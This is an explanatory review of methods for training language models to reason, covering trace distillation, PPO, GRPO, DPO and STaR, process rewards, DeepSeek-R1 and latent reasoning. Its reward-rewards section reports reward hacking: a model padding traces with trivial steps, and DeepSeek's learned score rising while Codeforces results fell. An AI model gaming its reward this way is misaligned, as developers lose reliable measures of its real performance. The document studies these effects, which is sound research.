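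Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, tested how much flawed reasoning in the training traces matters. For a set of multiple-choice questions about dates, they selected by hand the traces with correct reasoning and trained students on those alone. To their surprise, students trained on all the traces with correct final answers did 5 to 11% better. They suggest a trade-off between quality and quantity, since the stricter filter leaves fewer examples. In a much larger project, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers and found that none gave a significant improvement. Bad traces evidently harm benchmark scores less than one might expect, but that is little reassurance to a developer who wants valid traces as well as correct answers.

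Some developers show the teacher the answer in advance. The 2024 study asked its teacher to "think step by step why the answer is" the correct one, which reduced errors in the traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asked for a concise summary of the reasoning steps, beginning with the word "Okay". This produced usable traces for 2,408 of 2,674 examples. Such a trace reads like someone working towards an answer, although the teacher had the answer from the start. When the 2024 study trained its students to write these traces before answering, it was teaching them to produce text that the teacher had written as a justification.

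There is a further gap between a teacher's reasoning and the text a student sees. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that leading companies already hide their models' full traces or replace them with shorter summaries, which limits what others can distil from them. Students in their experiments could still learn from the summaries, but they were then imitating a summary of a trace, which may or may not reflect how the teacher reached its answer.

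Rules can also produce traces. MedReason, one of the survey's examples, searches a structured database of medical knowledge and turns the chain of linked facts it finds into written steps. If the database is right, the steps should be too. However, few other fields have such a database, and the trace doesn't record how a person or a model reasoned.

### From explanation datasets to distilled reasoning models

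Training models on reasons is older than chat assistants. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues had annotators highlight the evidence for their decisions when labelling texts, and datasets with written explanations followed in the next decade. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate computations on a "scratchpad" before giving a result. Researchers then found that very large models would write useful reasoning traces if prompted with a few examples, and by late 2022 they were using these short traces to train smaller models. In 2025, DeepSeek published the long traces of its R1 model and a set of smaller models distilled from it. The smaller models had become strong at mathematics without any reinforcement learning of their own.

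OpenThoughts is one of the largest open attempts to find out what makes this kind of distillation work. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, mostly with 31,600 examples each, changing one stage of the data preparation at a time. They then trained the final version from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The trained model scored 53% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, compared with 38% for the DeepSeek-R1 distillation of the same size.

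Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower on their target benchmarks. So a model that is better at solving problems doesn't necessarily write traces that students learn more from. They define the best dataset as the one that produces the highest-performing model, and *Beyond the Answer* (2026) likewise evaluates traces by how well the student does after training on them. This standard is sensible for building a capable model, but it favours traces that resemble human reasoning only if they also raise the student's score.

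Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested whether training on traces makes later reinforcement learning more effective. They fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.2-3B to write the trace and another to write only the final solution. Both versions used 43,500 mathematics problems from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, all with traces that ended in the correct answer. They then gave both versions reinforcement learning under three poor conditions: with only eight problems, with mostly wrong answer labels, or with the majority vote of the model's own answers instead of known solutions. The version trained on solutions didn't improve under any of these conditions, while the version trained on traces improved modestly with eight problems and with majority voting. In a model first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, traces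 helped under all three conditions.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the content of the traces made the difference, rather than the amount of training. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the traces came to about 1 billion training tokens and the solutions to 0.27 billion. The researchers call both amounts negligible next to the 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. That is fair for the model trained on that text, but the other model still got nearly four times as much training from the traces as from the solutions.

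## Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces

Reinforcement learning needs only questions and a way to score the model's own attempts at them, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply the traces. In each round of training, the model generates a batch of outputs, a program or another model gives each one a score (its reward), and a parameter update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch.

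Most of these updates depend on the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than expected. If a model already gets a question right nine times in ten, one more right answer leads to only a small update. Chen and colleagues divide the algorithms into four families, named after PPO, GRPO, DPO and STaR, and order them from the most computation required to the least.

### PPO and GRPO

John Schulman and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in 2017. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives its objective, the quantity that training makes as large as possible, as the average over sampled outputs of

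J(PPO) = (1/|o|) Σₜ min[ ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ]

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the output and Aₜ is the advantage at token t. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, the advantage is positive, and the model gave the token "95" a probability of 0.50 when sampling it. Raising that probability to 0.60 increases the objective, but raising it further does not, so one lucky sample can't change the model very much.

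PPO gets its advantages from two further networks. Developers train a reward model on pairs of outputs that people have ranked, so that it gives the better output the higher score. A value model predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished output. If it predicts 0.25 for the pen problem before the trace begins, and the output earns 1, the advantage at the start is about 0.75. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so PPO takes a lot of memory and compute. The reward is also hard to predict when traces are long. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, points out that a long trace may later revise or contradict its beginning, so its first half is a poor guide to the final reward.

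DeepSeek's researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without the value model. It samples a group of G outputs for the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Suppose the model tries the pen problem four times and only one output ends in 75. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an output shares that output's advantage. If three of the four had been correct, each of those would have got 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so GRPO gives the rarer result an advantage of larger magnitude.

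When the reward depends only on the answer, the model learns nothing from a group whose four outputs are all right or all wrong, because no reward differs from the mean. The version of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem before training and dropped the problems with no right answers or no wrong ones. They couldn't use their smaller models for graph puzzles, because those models got none of their 16 attempts right.

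The full objective in *DeepSeekMath* averages PPO's clipped expression over the group and subtracts a penalty:

J(GRPO) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β D }

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a reference model, usually the one that training started from. It is zero when the two give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. Chen and colleagues print a plus sign before β, but the minus sign is correct. Training maximizes this expression, so a plus sign would reward the model for moving away from the reference.

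GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources. When DeepSeek's researchers compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

### DPO and STaR

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023. It needs pairs of outputs to the same question, a preferred one o⁺ and a dispreferred one o⁻, such as a trace that ends in 75 and one that ends in 65. It has no separate reward model. Training minimizes

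L(DPO) = − log σ( β log [π(o⁺|x) / π_ref(o⁺|x)] − β log [π(o⁻|x) / π_ref(o⁻|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen starting model, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred trace and halves that of the other, then with β = 1 σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

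The survey's version leaves out "− log" but still minimizes the result. Minimizing σ itself would push it below 0.5 and teach the model to favour the trace that ends in 65. The omission looks like a misprint, because the survey's explanation in words is correct.

STaR is the simplest of the four. The model writes several traces for each question, and the developer keeps those that reach the right answer and trains the model on them with the usual supervised fine-tuning loss. The developer discards the other traces without training the model to avoid them. The cycle can then repeat.

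| Family | What an output competes with | What happens to a wrong trace | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The value model's prediction | It becomes less likely | Four: the model in training, the reference, the reward model and the value model |
| GRPO | The average of its group | It becomes less likely | Three, or two if a rule gives the reward |
| DPO | The other output in its pair | It becomes less likely relative to the right one | Two |
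| STaR | Nothing | The developer discards it | One |

*DeepSeekMath* compares training methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A method much like STaR worked clearly better when the traces came from the latest version of the model than when they all came from the starting version. GRPO did better still. The researchers attribute this to GRPO making wrong outputs less likely and weighting each output by its score.

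### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

All four families need a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. An outcome reward is based only on the final answer. Verifiable rewards of this kind can be a rule that compares the answer with a known solution, for mathematics, or a set of test cases, for code. Four invented traces for the pen problem show what such a rule misses.

| Trace | Outcome reward | Advantage of every token | With step rewards: first sum | With step rewards: second sum |
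|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95. 95 − 20 = 75. | 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 36 + 59 = 85. 85 − 20 = 75. | 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 36 + 59 = 95. 95 − 20 = 85. | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 36 + 59 = 85. 85 − 20 = 65. | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The valid trace and the trace with two wrong sums get the same outcome reward, because both end in 75. The model learns nothing about adding 36 and 59 from this group, because the written 95 gets +1 in one trace and −1 in another, which cancel, and the same happens to the written 85. In a real training run, correct sums lead to right answers more often than wrong sums do, so outcome rewards favour valid steps on average. But they don't stop a model from settling into invalid steps that happen to lead to a right answer.

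When Rahman and colleagues trained Llama models on eight problems, the training reward peaked in well under 100 training steps, faster than for Qwen models, but the Llama models generalized much less to new problems. They had produced right answers through reasoning steps that didn't justify them. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose in much the same way even when the researchers replaced up to 90% of the answer labels with wrong ones, which suggests that the model was memorizing the labels. Rahman and colleagues use "faithfulness" for whether the reasoning steps support the answer, which is closer to validity.

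A process reward scores each step. The right-hand columns of the table use the method in *DeepSeekMath*, which normalizes the step scores across the group and gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. If each correct calculation scores 1 and each wrong one 0, the written 95 gets an advantage of +2 and the written 85 gets −2. The correct subtraction 85 − 20 = 65 also gets a positive advantage, although its trace ends in the wrong answer.

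Step scores are hard to get. PRM800K, a dataset from Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, contains human judgments of individual steps, which researchers use to train models that score steps. Such judgments are expensive, and according to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of those in PRM800K are wrong, even though well-trained annotators made them carefully.

Math-Shepherd scores reasoning steps without human judges. A model completes a partial trace many times, and the latest step's score is the proportion of completions that reach the right answer. If seven of eight completions from "36 + 59 = 95" reach the right answer, 75, that step scores 0.875, and if only one of eight does so from "36 + 59 = 85", that step scores 0.125. This method is inexpensive and often sensible, but it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. If the prompt contained an answer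 key and the model copied from it every time, both steps would score 1, whereas PRM800K's human judges could still mark the wrong sum as wrong.

Learned scores also encourage reward hacking. A model could pad its trace with trivially correct steps such as "36 = 36" to collect more step rewards. DeepSeek's researchers saw reward hacking with their learned helpfulness score. As training went on, the score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming competitions, fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. Rule-based scoring is harder to exploit, though it still rewards lucky guesses.

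In their survey, Chen and colleagues conclude from DeepSeek-R1 that process rewards suit smaller models and outcome rewards suit larger ones. The discussion of process rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't support this, because it doesn't compare models of different sizes. It gives three reasons for avoiding process rewards: a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, it's hard to judge whether a step is correct, and using a learned model to score steps leads to reward hacking. None of these problems obviously goes away in a small model. DeepSeek's researchers also refused to use learned models to score final answers on reasoning tasks, so they preferred rules to learned scores. They write about "large-scale reinforcement learning", which describes the amount of training, and Chen and colleagues seem to have misread this as a claim about model size.

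Step rewards beat outcome rewards on the 1.3-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath*, which supports half of the survey's claim. But both kinds of reward came from learned models, and the comparison didn't include a large model. Outcome rewards can also work well on small models. Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) after DeepSeek's large-scale reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developer had tuned to follow instructions. The survey's claim is therefore untested. A test would train both small and large models with both kinds of reward.

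### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human examples might hold a model back, partly because written solutions often leave out checking and second thoughts. They therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and applied GRPO with 16 outputs per question for 10,400 steps. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the trace between the required markers. The researchers excluded mathematical proofs from the training questions because proofs are difficult to check automatically.

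R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although training did not directly reward either. In one trace, an intermediate version interrupted its algebra to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training.

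This is probably the best-known evidence that human-looking reflection can emerge from rewards for correct answers, but the count of reflective words would rise as traces got longer even if the model reflected at the same rate. The word "wait" became much more common after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum output length, which by itself caused a jump in trace length and accuracy. The model had also been trained on examples of human reasoning before this training began. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, including reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

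To test whether those earlier traces explained the result, the researchers used Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Its large improvement shows that reinforcement learning doesn't depend on a base model having read traces from reasoning models. Ordinary human writing, in which people also say "wait" and correct themselves, may still have contributed.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this in DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for the public, the researchers sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, another model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers preferred a first-person voice because users tend to find it more engaging, so R1 writes "I" more often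 than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person.

They then alternated supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An extra reward measured the proportion of words in a trace that were in the intended language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. For the second round of supervised fine-tuning, the researchers discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The scores below are percentages on AIME, on China's national high school mathematics olympiad (CNMO), and on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

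| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| After fine-tuning on the rewritten traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1, after the second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero and does slightly better on AIME, but it does noticeably worse on the Chinese olympiad. The two models differ in many other ways, so R1's readable style may not have caused the lower score. Still, these results give no sign that writing more like a person made the model better at mathematics.

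DeepSeek's researchers say R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. They also warn that these patterns may lead users to trust the model more than they should. R1's hesitation, use of "I" and habit of talking itself through a problem are part of a style that people chose, wrote examples of and selected for.

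### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's gain of 62 points on AIME could mean that training gave it new methods. Or the base model may already have been able to solve most of those problems occasionally, and training made it do so reliably. Researchers try to separate these explanations with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If the base model matches the trained model when given enough attempts, it probably had the abilities before training.

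*DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among the model's answers but not pass@k. The researchers concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not improved its fundamental capabilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) extended the test to several model families, training algorithms, and benchmarks in mathematics, coding, and visual reasoning. The trained models outperformed the base models when k was small but fell behind them when k was large.

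Training can lower pass@k even when it raises single-attempt accuracy. For example, a base model might solve one of two test problems 5% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. With a single attempt per problem, the average score rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model has about a 93% average chance of solving each problem at least once, compared with only 50% for the trained model. Training has shifted the model's outputs toward approaches that usually work and away from rare ones that sometimes did.

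However, pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would hit the right one on about 63% of problems. The 2025 paper also has evidence that doesn't rely on final answers. It found that the base models could plausibly have written the traces that the trained models produce.

Even so, whether an ability is "already there" in the base model is a matter of degree. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 35% of the time. In practice, this is a new ability, even though the base model could sometimes do each step.

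The 2026 results from Rahman and colleagues mostly support the view that training draws out existing abilities, at least in small models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after reinforcement learning on just eight problems. A run with 2,048 problems scored no higher at the same point in training. Eight problems can't contain much new mathematics, so the model must have learned to use what it already knew from a trillion tokens of mathematical text, or perhaps just to give answers in the expected form. Qwen2.5-1.5B also gained 7 points on science questions that the researchers chose because it had answered each one correctly in exactly one of 16 attempts before training.

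Rahman and colleagues also found gains in pass@k for k up to 16, so reinforcement learning does more than improve the first attempt. This is compatible with the 2025 result, since base models overtook trained ones only at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), however, argues that the right sequence of training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

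Distillation seems to be a more dependable way than reinforcement learning to give a model new reasoning patterns. The 2025 paper found that it could transfer patterns from the teacher that the student's base model lacked. *DeepSeek-R1* compared the two methods on a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1. With majority voting over 64 attempts, the scores were 60.0% and 83.3%, so the distilled model wasn't just more consistent.

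If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a base model can already write, much of what makes the resulting traces humanlike comes from the human text the base model was trained on. Rewarding correct answers reinforces whichever of the model's existing ways of writing improve the score, including mixing two languages in one trace.

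## Methods for six abilities and their benchmark results

The methods in Chen and colleagues' insight stage target particular ways of writing, such as planning before calculating or revising a wrong answer.

To tell whether such a method helps, a researcher needs the score of the same base model trained on the same problems without the method. Several of the experiments below include this comparison. Many of the experiments date from 2024 and used models such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, which are now several generations old, so the differences within each experiment matter more than the absolute scores.

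### Planning in pseudocode

CodePlan trains a model to write a plan in pseudocode before it writes its reasoning. Pseudocode is an outline that looks like a computer program but doesn't have to run. For the pen problem, the plan might be:

> total = red + blue
>
> left = total − sold
>
> return left

*Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-form Planning* (Wen, Guan and colleagues, 2024) has the model plan in code because code has ready-made forms for conditions ("if this, then that"), repetition and subtasks. The model then writes its steps in ordinary language, with the numbers filled in.

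They started from 2 million questions and responses from the web. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct each question together with its finished response, and it described the logic of the response in fewer than 200 words of pseudocode. The model in training then learned to write the plan Z from the question x, and the response Y from both:

L = − log P(Z | x) − log P(Y | x, Z)

Each plan in the training data therefore summarizes a solution that already existed. The examples don't show how people plan before they have a solution, when they often have to change the plan halfway.

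CodePlan should be compared with training the same model on the same questions and responses without plans. Mistral-7B scored 54.1% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K without plans and 59.5% with CodePlan. On a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of four words, its score rose from 37.5% to 57.5%. Across 13 benchmarks and three base models, the average relative improvement was 25.1%. On MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts, the relative gain grew from 6.3% for questions with two facts to 43.8% for questions with four. We'd expect this if plans help a model keep track of long problems.

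On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, Mistral-7B scored 23.2% before any of this training, 14.1% after training without plans, and 23.2% after training with CodePlan. CodePlan's gain therefore depends on the baseline, since it improved on training without plans by 9.1 points but only returned the model to its original score.

Wen and colleagues also tried plans in ordinary English, which helped less than pseudocode. Their measurements of the loss suggest a reason:

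| Training | Loss on the plan | Loss on the response |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | – | 0.689 |
| English plan | 0.351 | 0.337 |
| Pseudocode plan | 0.237 | 0.347 |

Both kinds of plan make the response about equally easy to predict. Pseudocode's advantage is that the plan itself is easier to predict. Wen and colleagues attribute this partly to the large amount of code in models' training data. They also add the losses for the plan and the response to get a total for each method. But these losses must be averages per token, since the loss for a whole response would be far larger. Adding averages over texts of different lengths doesn't give the loss of the whole output.

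If this explanation is right, CodePlan works well partly because language models are trained on so much code. Human planning has no obvious counterpart to this training.

### Several solutions to one problem

One way to train divergent thinking is to put several solutions in the same training example. In *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs*, Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2024) call this Diverse Chain of Thought (DCoT). They had GPT-3.5 write up to four traces for each question and kept the ones that reached the right answer. A DCoT model learns to write a user-chosen number of traces, k, one after another and then give a single final answer. The baseline model trained on the same traces, with one per example.

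DCoT raised the average scores of four small models by about two points each. Llama-2-13B, for example, went from 64.4% to 66.2% overall and from 42.5% to 44.3% on GSM8K. Results were mixed on types of task not in the training data. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the baseline version of Llama-2-13B scored 62.5%, while the DCoT version scored 53.5% when it wrote two traces. Puerto and colleagues conclude that there was no major deterioration on such tasks, which seems too favorable given that drop.

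Nearly all of the benefit came from the second trace, and a third or fourth usually added nothing. To find out how the second trace helped, the researchers read 31 cases in which Llama-2-7B was wrong with one trace and right with two. In 10 of these, the first trace had also changed between the two runs, so the second trace may not explain the improvement. In 15 of the other 21, the second trace used a different approach from the first. In the remaining six, it used the same approach but corrected a step, the conclusion or the way the answer was written.

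This is decent evidence that the model can find a second method when the first fails. But the researchers looked only at cases where the second trace had helped, and later traces can also introduce errors. In outputs with three traces, the third corrected a wrong answer from the second in 45 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 27. The researchers credit DCoT's gains to revision of the first answer, so the survey could just as well have classed DCoT under reflection.

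Reward-guided search generates varied reasoning steps when the model answers a question, not during training. The model proposes several next steps, and a separate reward model scores each one. The software keeps the best, has the model continue from those, and repeats the process. On the pen problem, the first candidates might be "36 + 59 = 95", "36 + 59 = 85" and "59 − 20 = 39". A good reward model would score the first and third highly, and the search would drop the second.

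The scores make the search practical. With three candidates at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete traces. A search that keeps only the best two partial traces after each step scores only 57 candidates (3 at the first step and 6 at each of the other nine). However, if the reward model gives a valid step a low score, the search discards that step and doesn't explore what could follow it.

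In this arrangement, random sampling produces the alternatives and another network evaluates them, whereas a person who thinks of two ways to solve a problem usually does both.

### Reasoning to a set length

L1 is the survey's main example of intuitive judgment, because it teaches a model to prefer traces of a certain length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training question, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

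r = correct − α × |target length − actual length|

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. They call the resulting model L1-Exact. They trained it further into a second version, L1-Max, which treats the number as a maximum:

r = correct × clip(α × (target length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, the two rewards for a target of 1,000 tokens are:

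| Answer | Tokens written | L1-Exact reward | L1-Max reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | 300 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

L1-Exact loses reward if it solves a problem in 300 tokens when the instruction specified 1,000, so it learns to follow length instructions. L1-Max is closer to judgment, since its reward is highest for the shortest trace that still reaches the right answer.

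Aggarwal and Welleck began with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. L1-Exact's average output length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, but the error was 20 to 40% on subjects outside its training. L1-Exact was about one point less accurate than the same base model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length instructions, and L1-Max matched that model's accuracy. The method gave users control over length with little or no loss of accuracy, but it didn't make the model better at mathematics.

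With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, an earlier method of controlling length without this training. S1 cuts a trace off when it reaches the limit, or inserts the word "Wait" to make the model continue. It scored lower partly because it often interrupted a trace in the middle of a step.

Aggarwal and Welleck also report that L1-Max averaged 47.8% over four sets of mathematics problems, while GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, averaged 45.6% with about the same number of generated tokens. But L1-Max was built on a model that had already been trained through distillation from DeepSeek-R1 and reinforcement learning on mathematics, so its higher score can't be attributed entirely to length control.

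Other developers soon adopted the method. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model with the L1-Exact reward for about 300 steps and then with the L1-Max reward for about 100, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Learning from revised attempts

RISE (Recursive Introspection) trains a model on corrections of its own mistakes. In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned each question into a series of attempts. Suppose the model answers 65 to the pen problem. The software adds a fixed message telling the model that its response is wrong and asking it to "introspect and correct" the answer. The model then tries again with the question, its first attempt and the message in its input.

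To make training data, the researchers let the model produce several attempts in a row, then got a better version of each reply, either from a stronger model or by taking the best of several samples from the model itself. The model trained on these improved replies, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. Replies with higher rewards counted for more in the loss. The researchers measured each reward against the average for that question, because otherwise easy questions, where rewards were already high, would have dominated the training.

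Qu and colleagues found that it was important to use the model's own mistakes. Imitating other models' revisions wasn't enough, because those revisions correct errors that the model in training might never make.

Over five attempts on GSM8K, RISE improved Llama-2-7B by 17.7% and Mistral-7B by 23.9%, while GPT-3.5, without this training, improved by only 4.6%. Models that learned only from their own samples improved less, with gains of 8.2% for Llama-3-8B and 6.6% for Mistral-7B. Corrections from a stronger model presumably explain much of the difference between Mistral-7B's two results.

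Qu and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the first, a program compares each attempt with the known answer and stops the series as soon as the model is right. This can make any model look good at correcting itself. A model that made five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of being right, would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of questions. In the second, the model makes all its attempts without feedback, and the most common answer counts as its final answer. This test is more realistic because a user with a new question has no answer key. Qu and colleagues also report that successive attempts by Llama-2-7B beat the same model's independent samples, so the benefit didn't come only from having more tries.

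However, neither test requires the model to decide whether its answer needs checking. A program decides this when the answer key is available, and otherwise the software makes the model try again even if its first answer was right. A RISE model has to find and repair the faulty step, but the fixed message tells it that there is one, so it needs less of the monitoring that is part of human metacognition.

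### Shorter traces and latent reasoning

Methods for unspoken reasoning all reduce what the model writes, but in different ways. Here is what each might leave of a trace for the pen problem:

| Method | Text before the answer |
|---|---|
| Full trace | First add the pens: 36 + 59 = 95. Then subtract the ones sold: 95 − 20 = 75. |
| TokenSkip | 36 + 59 = 95. 95 − 20 = 75. |
| Gradual removal, halfway through training | 95 − 20 = 75. |
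| AdaptThink, on an easy question | None |
| Gradual removal, at the end of training | None |
| Coconut | None, apart from internal states that no one can read |

AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to write a trace and when to answer directly. The reward favours direct answers as long as accuracy doesn't drop. In the results that Chen and colleagues collected, the AdaptThink version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averages 480 tokens on GSM8K and 6,679 on the much harder AIME competition.

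TokenSkip scores individual tokens in a training trace by importance, deletes the least important and fine-tunes the model on the rest. It mostly deletes words like "first" and "then", while numbers and symbols tend to remain. The shortened trace reads like notes, but a reader can still check the sums. Chen and colleagues list 86.7% on GSM8K for Llama-3.1-8B with this method, at an average of 214 tokens.

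Gradual removal goes further by training the model first on complete traces, then on traces without the first step, then without the first two, and so on until only the answer is left. At each stage, the model has to do a little more of the work internally. By the end, it answers the pen problem with just "75", either because it has learned to do the missing steps internally or because it has found another way to predict the answer.

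Coconut lets the model do more of this internal work. Normally, the network's final layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the software uses it to choose one token. That choice discards nearly everything in the hidden state. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 16 bits, while its hidden state contains 768 numbers. In latent mode, Coconut skips the choice and feeds the hidden state back into the network as its next input. After several rounds, the model returns to writing tokens and gives its answer.

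Soft tokens, another method in the survey, fall between written and latent reasoning. If the model gives "95" a probability of 0.7 and "85" a probability of 0.3, the next input is a blend of the two in those proportions, plus some random noise. The model can therefore carry both possibilities forward instead of having to pick one, as it would in a written trace.

Latent reasoning uses much less text but is usually less accurate. Chen and colleagues list a Coconut model based on GPT-2 that scores 34.1% on GSM8K with an average of eight tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B, they list a GSM8K score of 80.2% for a method that leaves out less important chunks of the trace, and 56.8% for one that compresses the trace into latent states. The two methods may have used different training data, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss of accuracy from latent reasoning.

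Latent reasoning also gives people no written steps to check. A reader can still spot a wrong sum in TokenSkip's shortened trace, but to find an error in Coconut's hidden states, researchers would have to work out what the numbers represent.

### Choosing a tool, calling it and reading the result

Chen and colleagues divide fact-finding into three stages. Suppose a user asks for the price of a €1.20 pen in US dollars, and the model can use a calendar, a calculator and a table of exchange rates.

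The first stage is choosing a tool. A common method turns the question and each tool's description into lists of numbers, q and d, that represent their meaning. It then picks the tool with the highest similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

This method would probably select the exchange-rate table, because the table's description mentions currencies. However, it typically selects only one tool, and the question also requires multiplication. A system called Vista handles combinations of tools by training a separate small model to choose them, based on whether the final answers are correct.

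Next, the model must call the tool by writing its name and inputs in the exact form the software expects, such as "rate(EUR, USD)". If the model swaps the currencies, the tool will still return a number, but the wrong one. Developers teach this step by fine-tuning the model on example calls or by rewarding correct inputs. The ReSearch method gives the model extra reward for writing its search queries between the right markers.

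Finally, the model has to read the result. The tool might return rates for thirty currencies when the model needs only one, so some systems shorten the result before the model sees it. If the rate is 1.10, the model multiplies 1.20 by 1.10 and answers $1.32.

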